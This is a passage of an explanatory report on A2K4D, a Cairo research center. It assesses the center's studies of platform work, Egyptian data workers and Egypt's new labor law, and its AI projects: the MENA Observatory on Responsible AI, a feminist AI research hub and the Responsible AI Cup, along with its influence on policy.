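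Fairwork's *Impact* counts 443 changes that 88 companies worldwide have agreed to make, including 65 that concern pay. Fairwork lists its Egyptian researchers' discussions with the ministry among its policy work, but acknowledges that it can be difficult to link a policy directly to its research.

### A new labor law

When the second report came out in March 2023, most platform workers had no clear legal status. A 2018 law required ride-hailing companies to register drivers for social insurance but didn't settle whether drivers were employees. The government had also not yet issued the regulations needed to implement its 2020 data protection law.

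Egypt has since replaced its labor law. The new law took effect on September 1, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Labour Law No. 14 of 2025 enters into force*. It gives people in "new forms of work" the same rights as other workers. It names remote work, part-time work, flexible work and job-sharing, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Flexible working comes of age in Egypt* (2026). The journalist Beesan Kassab also lists platform work in *Egypt: What's New in the New Labor Law?* (2025), possibly following an earlier bill. The final law more likely leaves platforms to a residual category that the labor minister can define.

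App workers might still qualify under the general definition of a worker, which covers anyone who works for pay under an employer's management or supervision. The labor ministry seems to think delivery workers qualify. Scoop Empire reported on a ministry campaign that promised contracts, insurance and training to delivery workers, including those who work through apps. But if a company disagrees, a courier has to prove that the app supervises him. The law accepts any kind of evidence, but Masaar points out that extracting electronic records may take technical expertise that few workers have.

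Cleaners are worse off because the law excludes domestic workers. Masaar argues that the exclusion no longer makes sense when a platform, rather than the household, assigns and oversees the job. The minister must consult unions and employers before issuing detailed rules, but Kassab notes that platform workers have no representation in that process, while large companies such as Uber and Talabat can represent themselves. Masaar earlier wrote four legal papers with the Fairwork Egypt team, so its agreement with the center on the need for reform is not entirely independent.

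### Women who sell through social media

Fairwork covers only platforms that arrange labor, so it leaves out women who sell goods through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The center studied this group separately, through thirty interviews. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Skills Development and Capacity Building Policy Brief* groups the resulting recommendations under formalization, gender, skills, and access to technology and knowledge. The main recommendation on formalization is to simplify procedures.

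Laila Mourad took a different approach to studying a similar group, spending six months with 25 women in Greater Cairo who cook at home and sell through food apps. In *What's Cooking?* (2026), she observes that policymakers increasingly treat market-based solutions as the way to empower women. Much of the center's advice fits that description. Simpler registration would help a woman whose business is growing, but it would do less for one who sells from home because she has children to look after and can't take other work.

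The center's Ford Foundation project also deals with new forms of work, but A2K4D describes it by its goals and gives no findings.

### Egyptians who train AI

Neither Fairwork round in Egypt covered online work, such as labeling images or rating search results for AI companies. The main evidence on this work comes from DiPLab, a research group that studies digital labor. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) uses 639 complete survey responses, collected in 2024 through paid tasks on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker, and ten focus groups with 26 participants in all.

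The respondents were mostly young men, and 60 percent had a bachelor of science or technical degree. They worked about 12 hours a week on platforms and earned an average of 2,793 pounds ($59) a month. Raymond and colleagues compare this with the minimum wage of 7,000 pounds a month, but that is for full-time work. For a 48-hour week, the minimum wage is about 34 pounds an hour, while the data workers averaged about 52. But nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month. For many, the larger problem was finding enough tasks and getting paid for them. One worker described waiting 39 days for Clickworker to release money, and 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to receive their pay.

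Workers also complained about how platforms distribute tasks. Some believed that being Egyptian lowered their pay, and one said that tasks worth $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. Another said that people who complained together about a rate cut were banned. Raymond and colleagues can't verify these claims without the platforms' data, and a survey offered as a paid task will miss people who have left or found better work. Still, they provide numbers on hours, income and education that Fairwork could not get from a handful of interviews per platform.

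DiPLab conducted the study separately from the center, but the two have ties. Myriam Raymond, the lead author, wrote a 2025 conference paper with Rizk on payments to Egyptian data workers. Antonio Casilli, another author, co-founded the International Network on Digital Labor. eTrade for all's *Promoting inclusion and decent work in digital jobs* describes a regional conference that the network organized with the center.

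## What do the center's AI projects do, and have they influenced policy?

In A2K4D's AI projects, staff mostly collect other people's research, run events and support outside teams, whereas they did the fieldwork themselves for the center's studies of platform work. The three main projects are an online observatory, the regional hub of a feminist AI network, and a contest for small companies that build or use AI.

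### The Observatory

The MENA Observatory on Responsible AI consists of a website and a program of events. It grew out of an earlier project on governing AI and data in Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Palestine and Tunisia, for which IDRC provided about 1.75 million Canadian dollars over 30 months. The Observatory now has its own grant of 1,199,000 Canadian dollars over 36 months, according to IDRC's *MENA AI Observatory*. In return, the center is supposed to produce in-depth studies, help policymakers build their skills and form a regional network.

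The Paris Peace Forum lists Birzeit University and the African Observatory on Responsible AI as the key partners of the center's observatory. Birzeit staff had already tried something similar in 2020, when they set up an online community for people who work with data in the region, with groups on health, farming, transport, social justice and the future of work. Some groups wrote proposals, while others got little further than initial ideas. *Building a Regional Data Community of Practice* lists a lack of institutional affiliation among the community's problems. The center's observatory should at least avoid that problem, because it has a host university and three years of funding.

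The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists 2023 as the year the Observatory began, but the center launched it publicly on February 4, 2024, at its fourteenth-anniversary workshop, after several years of development. The earlier date may refer to a first version of the site.

The site has a database of research by scholars from the region, searchable in English and Arabic. The team also publishes a glossary of AI terms, a blog, a podcast called *AI Explained: MENA Perspectives*, and a video series called *Aswat*, Arabic for "voices". Webinar subjects include AI in business, women's work and the African Union's AI strategy. Not all the audiences are academic, and the MENA Observatory on Responsible AI lists a recording from an event at an evangelical church in Cairo about AI's risks and opportunities.

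A post on the Observatory's blog makes the case for having an observatory and calls for research on AI and data that fits the region's circumstances. *MENA AI Observatory* (2025), from IRCAI, a research center in Slovenia under UNESCO's auspices, says the post identifies gaps the team found in the literature and explains how the Observatory could help fill them. The center has long made a similar complaint about innovation indices. A database can make existing research easier to find, which is useful in a region where people publish in several languages. But it can't supply studies that nobody has done, so the in-depth research that IDRC is funding matters more than the website.

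Some speakers at the center's events have made arguments that go well beyond missing data. In an August 2023 webinar, Aliah Yacoub, a philosopher at the company Synapse Analytics, argued that AI is itself gendered. Yacoub reasoned that men have historically defined how people recognize patterns and gain knowledge, that developers carry those ways into AI, and that the small number of women in the technology workforce (under 20 percent on average, by Yacoub's figure) makes the exclusion worse. The first claim is much harder to test than the last, which is easy to check and act on. Someone could reject the first entirely and still want more women on design teams.

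At a January 2024 event for the book *Arabic Glitch*, Laila Shereen Sakr, a media scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued that people's "data bodies" (their immigration papers, citizenship papers, tweets and so on) now have more impact than their real bodies. This describes the Egyptian seamstress and her identity card quite well, though it sounds overstated. Sakr also warned that archives strip records of their context. If so, collecting more data about such women won't be enough.

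### Feminist AI, from paper to pilot

The center hosted both talks as the MENA hub of the Feminist AI Research Network. The network belonged to the A+ Alliance, a coalition of technologists, activists and academics. The alliance formed in 2019 around the idea that automated systems should correct historical inequity as well as avoid reproducing it, according to its *Our Impact*.

Suppose a bank finds that its credit model gives women worse scores than men with identical records. Ordinary bias correction would close that gap. Researchers taking a feminist approach, as the network uses the term, would also ask why so many women have no records, and might start by building something for those women. In an interview with Carver (2026) in *Redesigning the Algorithm*, Rizk describes the approach as taking apart "oppressive systems" and then building inclusive ones. Rizk also stresses intersectionality,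 the idea that disadvantages such as those of class, race and gender compound one another.

The approach doesn't settle who decides which inequality to correct and how far to correct it. The network's coordinators faced a version of this problem. In *Incubating Feminist AI*, A+ Alliance's summary of the years 2021 to 2024, they concede that "no one knows what Feminist AI is" and say that workshops for new grantees were essential to give the teams a common vocabulary.

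IDRC supported the network with 2 million Canadian dollars over 36 months, according to IDRC's *Advancing research on feminist artificial intelligence to advance gender equality and inclusion*. The center shared the regional work with universities in Mexico and Thailand. Teams could apply for money in three steps:

1. **Paper:** The team studies a problem and works out what a system would need to do.
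2. **Prototype:** The team builds a version. By this point, under A+ Alliance's *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2023), it had to be past proof of concept and include a social scientist, a technologist and community organizers. It also needed an existing or proposed collaboration with a municipality.
3. **Pilot:** The team tries the system out with the people or institutions that would use it.

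The Argentine project AymurAI went through all three stages. Its developers first mapped out the theory, then worked with a judge and staff at a criminal court in Buenos Aires on software that removes names from rulings and extracts data about gender-based violence. They later won funding from another foundation to bring the software to more courts.

The network funded nine stand-alone papers, four projects that went on to conceive a prototype, and five that reached a pilot. The pilots were two Argentine projects, one Chilean, one Philippine, and a human rights toolkit with no single home country. None came from the MENA hub, but the hub started late. It held its first network meeting in December 2022, more than a year into the program.

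One of its two Egyptian projects is an AI tutoring system for community schools in Upper Egypt, the poor southern part of the country. The schools teach girls of different ages, and the system is meant to help their teachers with math lessons in Arabic. *Incubating Feminist AI* appears to count it among the four projects that had conceived a prototype. Soudi, Ali and colleagues (2023) presented the work at a conference in Dublin in *Generative AI-Based Tutoring System for Upper Egypt Community Schools*. Marwa Soudi, the lead researcher, is a doctoral candidate at Tallinn University in Estonia and co-founded an education company.

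In a March 2024 webinar for the hub, Soudi said that generative AI could turn difficult concepts into pictures, which would help in schools with few other materials. Soudi also said that the system should be explainable and that its designers should involve people with different kinds of expertise, including educators and engineers. These requirements are sensible, but neither the center nor the network reports a trial with pupils, so their accounts don't show whether girls learned more math, whether teachers found the system useful, or whether the schools had the devices and connections to run it. It is also unclear whether the paper won a prize. The summary lists it as the conference's best research paper, while A+ Alliance's *Middle East and North Africa Hub* says only that the organizers nominated it.

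The second project, "Feminist Data and MENA Languages", concerns the large language models behind chatbots. Its five leaders include Sakr and Mai ElSherief, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. Three of the five work at American universities. The team set out to define what would make a language dataset feminist and to examine how far language models follow the principles of "data feminism", a framework by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. The principles include challenging power, paying attention to context and making hidden labor visible.

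Researchers can test part of this by giving a model a sentence with a missing word, such as "___ shouldn't be allowed to drive," and recording how the model fills the blank. The sentences have to come from people who know the region, because a list written for American English would miss many local stereotypes. Principles such as making labor visible are harder to test, since they concern how a company made the model as much as what the model writes.

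The team was still in its research phase when it described these plans in A+ Alliance's *The Network of Arab Women in AI (NAWAI) is pioneering Feminist Data*, and it intended to create datasets that could later support a prototype. The network's summary lists the project as a stand-alone paper, and in March 2026 the university still described it as research to develop Arabic datasets. A finished, public dataset would probably be the hub's most useful output, because any company or university could test its own models on it.

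The original network ended in 2024. IDRC has since funded a successor, the Catalyzing Inclusive AI Research Network, with 2,347,400 Canadian dollars over 24 months, according to IDRC's *CIAIRN*. The most detailed plans are for regions outside the Middle East and North Africa (MENA). In October 2025 the A+ Alliance (2025) announced a program to take at least 15 women's rights organizations in eastern and western Africa from concept to implementation. In April 2026 the South and Southeast Asian hub invited applications for its own incubator, as IT for Change's *Inclusive AI Research Network* reports. Carver writes that the MENA hub also works within the new network, but the only hub-supported projects Carver mentions are the two from the original network.

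### The Responsible AI Cup

The center's newest project works directly with companies. In May 2024 it hosted a workshop on a tool that Soudi had developed with a team in Tallinn to help small and medium-sized firms evaluate their own AI systems. In October 2025 the Observatory launched the Responsible AI Cup, a contest for Egyptian startups and small firms that build or use AI.

Forty-one companies entered the first Responsible AI Cup, and five reached the final at the university on January 18, 2026: Rology, Cloudilic, AgriCan, Cluster and Zaher AI. American University in Cairo's *A2K4D Hosts the Inaugural Responsible AI Cup Awards Ceremony* (2026) mentions nine criteria but names eight: privacy, accountability, safety, transparency, fairness, human oversight, professional responsibility and human values. The ninth may have been environmental impact, a criterion for the second edition. The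 center paid for the top three prizes, and the other two finalists received honorary awards.

The second Responsible AI Competition, in 2026, offered $4,000, $3,000 and $2,000 to the top three companies. Companies had until September 10 to submit an expression of interest describing their AI product, and shortlisted companies then completed a detailed self-assessment, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Second Responsible AI Competition with $4,000 Top Prize*. The organizers also offered workshops and training, and scheduled the closing ceremony for November 24.

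In a self-assessment, a company has to say who is responsible when its system makes a mistake, what data it keeps and whether a person can overrule the software. A judge can spot a company that has no answer. Many small firms have probably never written this down, and the exercise may be more useful to them than the prize.

But good answers are weak evidence about the AI itself. To judge whether software that flags disease in medical scans is fair, for example, a judge would need its error rates for women and men, and for patients at rural clinics with older machines and at private hospitals in Cairo. To judge whether human oversight works, they would need to know how often doctors overrule the software and whether they are right to. A pitch and a questionnaire won't provide this information unless the organizers demand the data and have someone check them. The center's own work for Fairwork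 sets a higher standard, despite its small samples, because it includes worker interviews and published scores. The published accounts of the Cup give no scores and mention no interviews with patients, farmers or customers.

The contest also can't show how responsible Egyptian AI companies are in general, because firms chose whether to enter, and those with something to hide would probably have stayed out.

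### Recognition and influence

The Observatory's best-known success came in February 2025, when the Paris Peace Forum chose it from 770 submissions from 111 countries as one of 50 projects to present at the AI Action Summit in Paris. American University in Cairo's *A2K4D’s MENA Observatory on Responsible AI Pioneers Ethical AI in the Region* (2025) treats this as a sign of the Observatory's effectiveness. The forum's own listing gives webinars, publications, a video series and conference appearances as the project's achievements, but names no law or government decision that changed because of it. Also in 2025, IRCAI classed the Observatory as early stage and listed its needs as funding, public exposure and mentorship.

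According to Open AIR, the Observatory featured in dialogues on AI in Paris in March 2024 and in Cairo that November between the African Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Rizk had also co-authored a 2020 paper on bringing African priorities into AI policy. In its accounts of this work, the center does not identify anything in the African Union's AI strategy that came from it.

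Rizk's strongest claim to influence is in Egypt. A biography for a talk by Rizk (2025), in *Women, AI and Work in the ME & Africa*, calls Rizk "a major contributor" to the country's AI strategy and a member of the technical secretariat of the National Council for Artificial Intelligence. The council, which includes ministries, academics and companies, manages the strategy. According to ESCWA's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), the council based the first version on earlier work by two ministries, with input from independent experts and companies. Rizk therefore very likely had a real part in the process, but it is harder to say how large. The OECD (2024) also names Rizk at the front of its review of AI in Egypt, but in a long list with officials, company founders and other professors.

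Similar wording in the center's work and Egypt's AI strategies doesn't prove influence either. The 2021 strategy aimed to build up a domestic AI industry, which fits Rizk's complaint about imported models. According to the OECD's summary, the second strategy, for 2025–2030, promises better data for researchers and companies and help for small businesses. The center has asked for both for years, but almost any adviser would have recommended them. Better evidence would be a provision few others requested, such as a duty to include informal workers in the data behind welfare decisions, or to involve people affected by an algorithm in its design. The center has not pointed to such a provision in either strategy.

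The center may have another chance to influence policy. EgyptInnovate's *MCIT Spotlights Efforts to Empower Youth, Support Startups, Advance AI Governance* reports that in January 2026 Hoda Baraka, the government's national AI lead, said the communications ministry was developing a national framework for AI governance. She was giving the keynote at the Responsible AI Cup, where she also sat on the jury. The ministry was the contest's patron and is sponsoring the second edition, so the center might be able to propose ideas for the framework through these contacts.

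Rizk's biography also claims policy impact in three older areas: open source software, ride-hailing regulation and the right to information. The ministry did adopt an open source strategy, which the center says Rizk's team drafted. The ride-hailing claim is more surprising, because Rizk and Schonwetter later criticized the fees in Egypt's rules. Rizk may have influenced other parts of the rules, or may have opposed the fees without success.

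The right to information is the clearest example of work that has not produced a result. In 2011 Rizk co-wrote a policy paper on the subject for a new political party. The next year, as the center's director, Rizk worked with rights groups, journalists and a cabinet research office to draft a freedom of information law, which the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights (2012) published. The 2014 constitution requires the state to disclose information and to regulate access by law, but Egypt still has no such law. Masaar argues in *Egypt's Open Data Policy* that the government's newer policy on open data is fragile because of this gap, broad exceptions and a lack of independent oversight.

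### The price of access

A research center in Cairo can do little to influence national policy without talking to ministries, whose officials hold the data, write the rules and decide whom to consult. The center risks softening its criticism to keep those contacts, and its events could make the government look more committed to responsible AI than it is. Critics in Egypt also run personal risks. Lina Attalah, who worked with Rizk on both the 2011 paper and the 2012 draft law, now edits the news site Mada Masr and has faced criminal charges for her journalism.

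Rizk has continued to criticize government policy. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, Rizk argued in the handbook chapter on AI and inequality that no government in the region had put inclusion and political participation at the top of its agenda. Rizk has also criticized the COVID-19 grant, the state's favoritism toward large businesses and, with Schonwetter, the way Egypt passed its data protection law. Rizk was already advising on the AI strategy by 2020, so at least some of this criticism could have put that role at risk.

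Most of this work concerns economic policy, though, and much of it appeared in English with foreign publishers and universities. Rizk and Schonwetter warn about facial recognition and political surveillance, but only as general dangers. The center has no project on how Egypt's police or security agencies use AI. That is understandable, and the center might not be able to do its other work if it had one.

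The Cup has the same limits. In Rizk's own account of data lock, the state and large companies hold power, but in the contest it is startups and small firms that have to prove they are responsible. An official from the ministry helps judge them.
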